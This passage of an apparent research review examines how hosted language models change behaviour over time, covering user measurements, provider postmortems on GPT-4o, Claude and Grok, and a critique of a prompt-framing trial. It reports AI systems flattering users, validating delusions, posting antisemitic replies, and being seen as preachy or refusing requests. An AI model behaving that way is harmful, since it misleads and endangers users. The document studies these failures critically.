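The evidence is strongest for Mistral. On 27 September the app renamed its incognito mode "Temporary chat", and the next day its separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of the product in phases, and Vasilyev's account had just moved. The comments became about three times as long, the scores milder and the model less confident. For five of the eight measures he examined, the daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The new system was also more consistent, with a same-day difference of 0.46 points, down from 0.66, so the monthly average of 0.55 is not representative of either system.

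Vasilyev noticed the change in Sonnet 5 because he asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it gave the end of August. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and smaller in effect. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed in size. Sonnet 5.5 reported a cutoff of June when it appeared in the app on 28 September, so it was not the cause.

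A model's account of its own cutoff is unreliable, but here it let Vasilyev sort the days without looking at the judgments. He then checked all 475,020 ways of choosing six of the 29 days to see how often the chosen days differed from the rest by as much as the actual six did. The difference in how contested the reforms seemed had a p-value below 0.0001.

That p-value is too small, because the test treats all days as interchangeable and the six days fell within a single week. Anything else unusual about that week would also have separated them from the rest. Shifting the same pattern of days along the series gives only 29 arrangements, so a test that kept the pattern intact could not give a p-value below 0.03. The better evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the period, when Sonnet 5 again gave January as its cutoff. Comment length and contestedness returned to normal that day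 and moved away from normal again the next day.

The change in Opus 5 was visible only in its judgments. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, it gave far more zeros (no material long-run effect) at both effort settings. Its answers were also less confident and used words such as "uncertain" and "contested" about twice as often. The comments were no longer than usual, and the reported cutoff stayed the same. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5.

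Vasilyev did not test the five days directly because he had picked them by looking at the results. Instead, he compared all nine days before the release with all the days from the release onwards, and 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly. He probably chose that dividing line after seeing where the episode ended, so this test isn't wholly independent. If something that varied at random each day, such as the order of the items, had produced the five unusual days, the chance of all five falling among the first nine of 30 would be about 1 in 1,100.

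Ordinary days also fell between the unusual ones. An update that Anthropic installed and later withdrew would normally affect consecutive days, so the alternation fits a service that sent requests to different versions on different days. Vasilyev does not know what caused the alternation.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Much larger changes have appeared over longer intervals. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who express delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each beginning with one of 14 opening messages. Graders looked for four positive behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, and four negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

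In early October 2025, the researchers tested OpenAI's `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias meant to match the model in ChatGPT. They compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they based their study. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but on the order of ten times as much positive as negative in October.

The two tests used the same opening messages, the same kind of simulated user and GPT-5 as the grader, but different people ran them. SpiralBench called each provider's API, while Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The August figures also come from a larger set of 30 openings, which Kirgis and colleagues cut to the 14 they had used.

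GPT-4o serves as a control because both groups also tested it, and its results were about the same in August and October. A general difference in the simulated user, the instructions or the grading would probably have affected GPT-4o too. This comparison would not reveal a difference that affected only GPT-5, such as a setting in one group's software. SpiralBench's published findings from that summer raise another doubt, since they described ChatGPT-5 as much less flattering than GPT-4o and more likely to push back. Those findings could still be consistent with the August ratio if GPT-4o did even worse, or if they referred to a different GPT-5 endpoint.

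With 14 conversations on each date, a small change would mean little. But run-to-run variation is unlikely to reverse a ten-to-one ratio, so the service probably changed. Some change was to be expected because this alias is meant to follow ChatGPT.

The alias did not match ChatGPT closely. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, and referred users to outside help only a fortieth as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website did worse. Researchers who monitor the API can therefore miss a change on the website, or report one that website users never experienced.

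### A disputed change in GPT-4o

A change in an alias is unsurprising, but Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports one in a dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. In Liu's experiment, an agent chooses among 11 instructions, such as "solve step by step", and writes an answer. GPT-4o compares this with an answer written under a fixed instruction. If the agent's answer wins, the software gives the chosen instruction more weight, and if it loses, less. Liu then measures how much training on one kind of task (A) affects the weights that the agent later learns on another (B):

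γ = ‖w_(A→B) − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖

Here w_B is the list of weights after training on B alone, and w_(A→B) is the list after training on A and then B. The coefficient is zero only if the two lists are identical.

In eight runs in May 2026, γ for text followed by visual tasks ranged from 0.74 to 1.74 and averaged 1.18. In all eight runs in June it was exactly zero, as it was for the reverse order. Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, shows that the two batches differ but does not identify the cause.

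A broken pipeline would explain the zeros better. In the procedure that Liu describes, every verdict changes a weight, whether the answer wins or loses. Even random verdicts would almost certainly leave the two lists slightly different after 30 rounds. Exact zeros in all 16 measurements suggest that the weights never changed, perhaps because no usable verdicts reached the software. The requests went through a proxy called api2d, which could have returned errors or empty replies.

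The paper contains other signs of such a fault. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, all the weights were equal and the recorded accuracy was zero. Liu excluded that result as a data artifact. Exact zeros also appeared in 29 of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers and in 25 of 30 with a Qwen model. When Liu called the same GPT-4o snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, on 27 June, the effect returned in all ten runs of one comparison, with averages between 0.95 and 1.25.

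Liu takes this recovery as confirmation that the May effect was real and that a change of version caused the June zeros. That would require OpenAI to have changed a fixed snapshot and then changed it back, or to have served different versions through the two routes. A fault in the first route could explain the zeros without either assumption. The paper also contradicts itself about the most important check, a replication on OpenAI's official API, which one section lists as completed and another says nobody attempted. The raw replies from June could settle the question, because errors in them would mean there was no drift to explain, while valid verdicts would mean the fault lies elsewhere.

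### An identifier documented as fixed

Huang's experiments on yes/no questions provide better evidence of models changing while their names stay the same. They used direct API calls and recorded the date of every answer. For three models, Huang sent thousands of identical prompts again after days or weeks. The table covers the pairs of answers in which both were readable.

| Model | Time between answers | Pairs | Same answer |
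|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

The two Claude models were very stable. Luna's flip rate was 14%, which fits ordinary run-to-run variation in a model that is often close to undecided, rather than drift. The rate was no higher after a longer wait. Luna's answers matched 85.7% of the time after about 14 days and 82.5% after about 3 days, though only 126 pairs had the shorter gap. Its average stance on the dilemmas also moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the flips in opposite directions cancelled out.

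Claude Sonnet 4.6 did change, although Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind its identifier. When Huang repeated his questions through the same command-line client after seven weeks, the model's preference for the option printed first had moved by −0.091. That is larger than the whole difference between his earlier client answers and his later API answers, which was −0.057 on the same measure:

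−0.057 = −0.091 (time) + 0.034 (everything else)

The second term has a 95% interval from −0.028 to +0.153, so the client itself may have had no effect. The calculation uses only 11 matched groups of questions. The average stance of the two stable Claude models moved by at most 0.007 between collections, but this is a different measure on different models, so it gives only a rough idea of how unusual a movement of 0.091 is.

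The least stable part of Sonnet 4.6's behaviour was whether it reasoned at all. In the adaptive setting, the model adjusts how much it reasons to each question. In late July, at low effort, it used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. A developer who used the same setting all summer could therefore have received different amounts of reasoning at different times. Since reasoning changes how strongly wording affects the answers, a change in how often the model reasons could be mistaken for a change in its opinions.

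### Narrowing down the cause

Huang's results could reflect changes in hardware, numerical precision, routing or the code that controls reasoning, so they do not show that Anthropic broke its promise about the weights. Outsiders can often establish that a service changed but can rarely tell which layer was responsible, because many changes have the same symptoms. For example, new weights, a new system prompt or a shorter reasoning budget could each make a chatbot more hesitant.

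Some comparisons rule out causes. Results at the two effort settings of Opus 5 rose and fell together from day to day, with a correlation of 0.93, so the effort setting was not responsible. Anthropic has published only one version of the Opus 5 system prompt, dated 24 July, so no documented edit to it explains the episode. The weights, the router, the safety filters or unpublished instructions could still be responsible.

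Other checks would have helped and taken little extra work. Sending the same prompts to an app and to the matching API on the same day can show whether a change is confined to the app, which would point towards its system prompt or router. A second account would help detect phased releases such as Mistral's. During that migration, two people could have asked Vibe the same question on the same day and received answers from different systems, even though neither person's answer had changed since the day before.

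An open model running on the researcher's own computer would be a good control for the researcher's software. Its weights and settings stay fixed, so if its answers shift on the same day as those of the commercial services, the fault is probably in the prompts or the scoring. Cen and colleagues had no such control for the step on 3 September.

Outside observers usually need the provider's help to be certain which layer of the service changed. For example, Parasail confirmed that new hardware had caused the change Stability Monitor detected.

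## Reports from providers and users

A provider can find out which layer of its service changed because it has the deployment records and can restore an earlier version. Providers have published their findings after some of the worst failures. These companies have reputations to protect, and few of their accounts include enough data for anyone else to check them.

### A change in training: GPT-4o in April 2025

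On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many of them used the faulty version.

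The sycophancy arose in training, where OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. For example, an honest reply might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total if user ratings count for less than 0.6 times as much as the main signal. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with fresher data and changes to memory, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

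Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Restoring the old version brought back the old behaviour, which is good evidence that the update caused the new behaviour. But OpenAI did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

The results of OpenAI's pre-launch tests were good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The group liked the new version, but the test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that training had just begun to reward. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it made no prominent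 announcement that could have explained the new behaviour to users.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving layer

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

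A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get a long run of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

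The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. Before drawing a token, the software discards very unlikely ones, so it has to find the most probable candidates across many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. This happened because different parts of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and so ranked different tokens highest. In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which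 had been hiding a bug in the fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. For certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results and could exclude a token that was clearly the most likely, whereas ordinary batch effects only change the choice between nearly tied tokens.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the problem in Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there too.

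Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The initial routing error was also too rare for ordinary tests to detect. If Sonnet 4 normally passed 70% of a test's questions and every misrouted request failed, the pass rate would drop by only about half a percentage point. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take more than 100,000 attempts in each of the two groups being compared. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

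Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an early notice attributing a 56.5-hour degradation of Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the "inference stack", the software that runs the model. The notice covered only a small part of the problem.

### Grok's system prompts

Editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X. In May 2025 it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said, as quoted by Gizmodo, that an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

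Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

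A worse failure followed in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to separate code brought back a set of discarded instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

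xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter. It blamed three of the restored instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok continue in the spirit of whatever hateful posts were already in the thread. xAI published no figures from the ablations, so readers can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the line added at the weekend also played a part.

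Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the first of the blamed lines is missing from the prompt history xAI had published since May. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Later in July, xAI changed the prompt again because Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Willison found the fix, a new line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, in the public copy.

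### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 is a series of complaints about the quality of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the symptoms to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API.

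| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning setting lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, which lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium, was deliberate. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product, and most users stayed on the new default. When Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, one user replied that he had learned of it only when the quality of the output collapsed, and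 that he had lost about a day's work as a result.

The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server no longer had the earlier text in its cache, so the software would delete old reasoning once before sending the conversation again. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. This would have looked like within-conversation drift, although the trigger was a long break, not the length of the session. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes led to separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

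The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. It passed several weeks of internal tests. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no sample size or error bars for the drop. When an evaluation is picked out because its score fell, the drop may overstate the real loss, although the agreement between two models makes pure chance less likely.

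Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug that deleted reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code review. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now intends to have more of its staff use the public version. It did not report how many users each change affected.

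Anthropic's explanation had also expanded over time. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny cited the lower default and the introduction of "adaptive thinking" with Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) notes that the later postmortem went further and added to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power.

*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) presents unusually detailed evidence for a user complaint about Claude. Stella Laurenzo and Ben Vanik analysed 6,852 session files from their work on a compiler, containing 234,760 tool calls. From mid-February, the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. They also reported that the model was reasoning much less.

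Cherny answered that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning in February, so its absence from the logs did not mean that the model had stopped reasoning. This objection does not apply to the ratio of reads to edits, which is visible whether or not the reasoning is displayed. But that ratio comes from one project, and Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking had both arrived in early February. A decline that began in mid-February also came before all three changes in the postmortem, so they can't have started it. Nothing in the postmortem supports the report's suggestion that Anthropic was cutting reasoning when its servers were busy. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concludes that the complaints were based on real problems. This is a fair conclusion about the complaints as a whole, but it does not confirm each user's dates or explanation.

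### Weighing users' complaints

Users often notice faults that a provider's tests miss. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the spring repairs possible. In September 2026, OpenAI also worked with users to find and fix several defects behind complaints about GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

Complaints also appear when nothing has changed. In an anecdotal account from a January 2026 Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, someone who runs a consumer product built on a language model wrote that heavy users always report a decline, even when all his statistics show none. Several times he accidentally ran what amounted to a placebo test when he announced a fix before it had reached the live service, and users immediately praised the return of the old quality.

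He suggested several reasons. People who say they are repeating the same task may be working on a program that has grown for another month. They may have dropped some helpful detail from their prompts as they became more confident. Their expectations also rise, which another participant compared to the end of a honeymoon. A third found Claude worse in the afternoons, when Americans come online, but admitted that he might be more tired by then.

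Even if an agent never changes, many users will have bad days by chance. If an agent fails 20% of tasks, independently, and a user gives it ten tasks a day, at least five will fail on about 3% of days. Over 20 working days, nearly half of all users will have at least one such day. With 100,000 users, about 3,300 will have one on any given day, and if even a few dozen of them post about it, it will look to readers like a widespread decline. People who had an ordinary day have little reason to post. In the January discussion, one user who spent about eight hours a day with Claude Code said it was getting better.

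Polls of readers have the same weakness. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, complained that Claude had become preachy and asked readers whether they had noticed it pushing back harder. Of 168 voters, 36% said it had become far too preachy and 39% reported no problems. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points on each figure, but these voters chose to answer a poll inside an article that criticised Claude.

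After Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help Grush with a story about aliens and religion, he sent the same prompts in a new conversation, and the model complied. Run-to-run variation could therefore explain the refusal. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safety rules, but an occasional refusal can't establish this without a record of how often the model refused before.

### A daily test of Claude Code

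An independent tracker run by Marginlab tests such complaints against measurements. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Bench-Pro, using the same command-line program that customers use. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how far the pass rate must move to count as statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Attempts | Change needed |
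|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8% |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8% |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3% |

The daily result is almost useless for settling an argument. Even a true fall of 13.8 points would be detected only about half the time, and a fall would have to be about 20 points to be detected 80% of the time. A month of daily tests on an unchanged service would also produce one or two false alarms. In the discussion on frontpage, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That is 30 to 60 times the tracker's 50 attempts a day, which its operators estimated would already cost $100 to $150 at API prices.

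The monthly figure is more informative. In late January 2026 it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4%. A member of the Claude Code team then disclosed a fault in the software surrounding the model that had lasted from 26 to 28 January. But only 100 to 150 of the month's attempts were made on those days, so the fault could explain the whole drop only if Claude had failed most of its tasks on them. Something else, or chance, probably contributed.

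The tracker would almost certainly have missed the system-prompt change in April. That change lasted four days, or about 200 attempts. With that many attempts, the threshold would be roughly 7 points, and Anthropic measured a loss of 3%. The tracker can therefore show no change when there is a real fault, and a user who complained that week could have been right.

### What providers promise about stability

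Providers' promises cover only some of the layers that can change an answer. The table lists each promise with a change it did not prevent.

| Company | Promise | Change that still occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The weights behind an API identifier stay fixed | Routing and token-selection faults, August 2025 |
| Anthropic | No reduction in quality because of demand, time of day or server load | Lower default reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 |
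| OpenAI | Announcements of ChatGPT updates, even subtle ones | Accidental cut to Extended reasoning, January 2026 |
| xAI | Publication of Grok's system prompts | Unpublished instructions, July 2025 |

None of the six changes described in Anthropic's two postmortems involved new weights, so the company kept its first promise even though users got worse answers. A developer who pinned a snapshot and called the API directly would have avoided the Claude Code changes of 2026 but not the serving faults of 2025.

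Anthropic also states that it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the lower default contradicts this statement depends on what counts as the model. The weights were the same and anyone could select the high setting again, but Anthropic knew from its own tests that the new default was slightly less capable. Several participants in the discussion on frontpage had already objected to the narrower wording from 2025, which rules out only three motives for reducing quality. Outsiders who measure a reduction in quality still can't observe the motive for it.

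The promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode applies only to changes the company knows about, so it could not cover accidental ones such as the cut to Extended reasoning. OpenAI also keeps the right to point its aliases at new models.

### How often such faults occur

Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because providers choose which ones to explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail, but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the faults. It might never have published an explanation if the load-balancing change of 29 August had not multiplied the misrouted requests from the original 0.8%.

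A count of "degraded performance" notices on providers' status pages would mix outages with changes in model behaviour. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) concerns requests that returned errors and does not mention worse answers. Eight minutes after it appeared, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) stated only that the company was investigating a potential issue.

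Testing a fixed list of services on a schedule, whether or not anyone had complained, would give a better estimate. Chauvin and colleagues did this with 53 endpoints. Providers would still have to explain what had changed at each endpoint the tests flagged.

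## Trials of cognitive framing as a remedy

Users can't repair a provider's router or undo a change to its model, but they can change their prompts. Lee and Park tested whether a cognitive framing can make a model's decisions more consistent. A cognitive framing is a prompt that makes the model organise its input by categories from theories of mind or knowledge. They call their prompt format the Cognitive Kernel Model (CKM), although it doesn't change the language model itself.

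### Facts, guesses and feelings in separate slots

People usually have some sense of whether they saw something, worked it out or felt it. A language model receives all three as one unlabelled stream of tokens. Lee and Park argue that a model may therefore treat a guess as a fact or let emotional language affect its logic, and that its answers vary because it can read the same mixed input in several ways. CKM makes the model sort the information into Fact (given or verifiable), Heuristic (inferred or assumed) and Emotion (feelings, values and priorities) before it chooses an action.

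Suppose a student writes: "Our group presentation is tomorrow. Minji hasn't answered my messages since noon, so she must have forgotten her slides. I'm furious. Should I make them myself, phone her or tell the teacher?" A model using CKM might fill in the five slots like this:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The presentation is tomorrow. Minji has not answered since noon. |
| Heuristic | Minji has forgotten her slides (inferred). |
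| Emotion | A code for anger, with an intensity of 4 |
| Action | A code for "phone her" |
| Reason | Her silence does not show that she forgot, and a call would settle it today. |

The format could help here if it stops the model from treating "she must have forgotten" as fact. With state carry-over, the software later shows the model this completed record and prompts it to decide again.

Lee and Park gave 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI eight dilemmas from students' daily lives, written in Korean, and repeated each prompt ten times. They chose dilemmas with no objectively correct answer to avoid confusing consistency with accuracy. Across all their experiments, they collected 37,403 observations. The main results cover 12 newer models and 19 older ones, with some models in both groups.

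### A small rise in similarity

The first measure was embedding similarity. For each set of ten replies, Lee and Park averaged the ten embeddings and calculated how close each reply was to that average. This gives higher numbers than comparing the replies with one another, because every reply is part of the average. If c is the average similarity between pairs of replies, then for ten replies

score = √((1 + 9c) / 10)

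Ten completely unrelated replies, with c at zero, would still score 0.32.

Among the newer models, CKM raised the score by 0.021 from a base of about 0.95, and all 12 models improved. In terms of pairs, the score rose from roughly 0.90 to 0.94. The older models gained 0.016 on average, and 17 of the 19 improved. The gain varied by company, from 0.031 for the older GPT models to 0.001 for the older Claude models.

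Lee and Park emphasise a standardised effect size, Hedges' g, which reached 3.08 for the newer models. Researchers often call 0.8 large. But g divides the average change by how much the results vary, and here the change was 0.021 and the spread only about 0.007. The high value shows that the models changed by similar amounts, but it is weak evidence of whether a user would notice. Lee and Park acknowledge this, and reply that 0.021 is 42% of the distance between the starting score and the maximum of 1. However, a score of 1 would require all ten replies to have the same embedding, which few people asking for advice need.

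The result also depends on the embedding model. Lee and Park found essentially no effect with another model, MiniLM. They explain that MiniLM suits English and gives nearly all Korean texts very high similarities, which leaves no room for improvement. This is plausible, but they chose their embedding model partly because the alternatives had shown no effect. A second multilingual embedding model would be a fairer check.

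A more serious problem is that CKM makes the model copy out part of the question. Every reply about Minji would list the same facts, so two replies could look alike even if one recommended phoning her and the other recommended telling the teacher. For the older models, the main similarity score used the text of the fact list and the reason but omitted the action code. When Lee and Park used the full output, g fell from 1.18 to 0.61, and 14 of the 19 models improved.

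They also calculated how consistently models chose the same action, on a scale where 1 means the same choice every time:

action consistency = 1 − H / log₂ |A|

where H is the Shannon entropy of the chosen actions and |A| is the number of possible actions. The average was 0.69 without CKM and 0.65 with it. Lee and Park set this measure aside because it varied little and did not consistently favour either condition. But it is the measure closest to what someone asking for advice would care about, and it gives no sign that CKM made the decisions steadier.

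The theory predicts that sorting should help most with ambiguous dilemmas. It did among the older models, where the gain was 0.046 for ambiguous dilemmas and 0.019 for the others. Among the newer models the gains were nearly equal, at 0.042 and 0.044. These two figures conflict with the overall gain of 0.021, which should fall between them because the two groups together contain all eight dilemmas. Lee and Park may have calculated them from a different version of the similarity score.

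### What the 82% fall compares

The trial's most striking result was an 82% fall in the newer models' flip rate, from 38.5% to 6.9%. The models used CKM in both conditions. In the first, each model decided twice without seeing its earlier answer. In the second, the software showed it that answer, including the action code, before it decided again. Six of the 12 models never flipped, which is also what would happen if a model simply copied the code.

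The comparison therefore measures the effect of state carry-over and not of the three categories. To separate them, a researcher would need four conditions, and the trial's main conditions include only three of these:

| Flip rate, newer models | Earlier answer not shown | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No framing | 8.0% | Not tested |
| CKM | 38.5% | 6.9% |

If the three figures are comparable, CKM without carry-over made decisions far less stable than no framing did. With carry-over, decisions were 1.1 percentage points more stable than with the unframed prompt. No condition tested whether a model is just as stable when it sees its own earlier answer in ordinary prose.

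The figures may not be comparable. In a note to the results, Lee and Park write that all the conditions followed the carry-over protocol, but then describe the unframed one as single-turn. The unframed replies came from an earlier experiment in which each model answered only once per conversation, so the researchers may have calculated flips by pairing separate runs. If so, their claim that only CKM lowers the flip rate below the unframed level rests on comparing models that could see their previous answer with models that could not.

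Flip rates with carry-over also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped in 64% of pairs, while the other 11 newer models averaged about 1.7%. Rates among the older models ranged from 1% to 85%. Lee and Park suggest that some models treat their earlier answer as a fresh problem, or have learned in training to improve on a previous answer instead of keeping it.

Lee and Park excluded one newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, from the main results for three reasons. OpenAI had announced its retirement two days before data collection began, users had reported that it was following instructions less well, and it was the only newer model that flipped more with carry-over (28.1%) than without it (23.1%). They admit that they adopted the third reason after seeing the data. A retirement notice does not by itself change a model's behaviour, and they have no evidence that OpenAI altered this one.

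The exclusion favours CKM in some comparisons but not in others. Including GPT-4.1 mini shrinks the fall due to carry-over from 82% to 77%. But this model also flipped 67.9% of the time without framing, so including it would raise the unframed average from 8.0% to 12.6%, while the average for CKM with carry-over would rise only to 8.5%. Lee and Park report the results both ways and find that every main result keeps the same direction.

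### Whether the categories matter

Lee and Park ran two further experiments on the 12 newer models to find out whether the categories or merely the format raised similarity. CKM answers use JSON, a text format that labels every item, so the first experiment tested JSON and the categories separately. The second used three sham prompts, which imitate the form of CKM without its categories. One asked for a colour, an animal, the weather, a food and a mood. Another asked for a time, place, participant, activity and object, and the third used meaningless symbols.

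| Prompt | Similarity, first experiment | Similarity, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No framing | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| JSON without the categories | 0.977 | |
| Categories in ordinary prose | 0.981 | |
| Each of the three shams | | 0.962 |
| Full CKM | 0.985 | 0.974 |

In the first experiment, Lee and Park recalculated similarity after removing the labels and punctuation that all JSON replies share. The gain from JSON alone disappeared, but the gain from the categories remained. The gain from the categories is the best evidence for CKM, because prose replies that used them were more alike than unframed replies, and neither contained JSON. In a smaller test, raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 lowered similarity by 0.041 among unframed replies and by 0.022 among prose replies that used the categories.

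Lee and Park then used the second experiment to divide up the total gain of 0.022. They attributed 45% to structure, because the shams scored 0.010 above the unframed prompt, and 55% to the categories, because CKM scored 0.012 above the shams. But these scores include the JSON labels. By the logic of the first experiment, much or all of the 45% could come from labels making the texts look alike without changing what the models decided.

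Comparing CKM with the shams avoids that problem because all of them use JSON, but the sham that asks for animals may be less consistent for another reason. A dilemma about a presentation doesn't suggest any particular animal, so a model may name a cat in one run and a rabbit in the next, which adds variation that CKM's fact slot does not. However, the sham that asked for times and places, which a dilemma often supplies, was no steadier than the one that asked for animals, which counts against this objection. Also, CKM's advantage over the sham with meaningless symbols was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

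Lee and Park collected the sham replies on 23 and 24 April 2026 but reused unframed and CKM replies from mid-March, so any change in the hosted models between those dates would affect the comparison. In the table, the score for an unchanged prompt can also differ between experiments by 0.008 for the unframed version and 0.011 for CKM, about as much as CKM's advantage over the shams.

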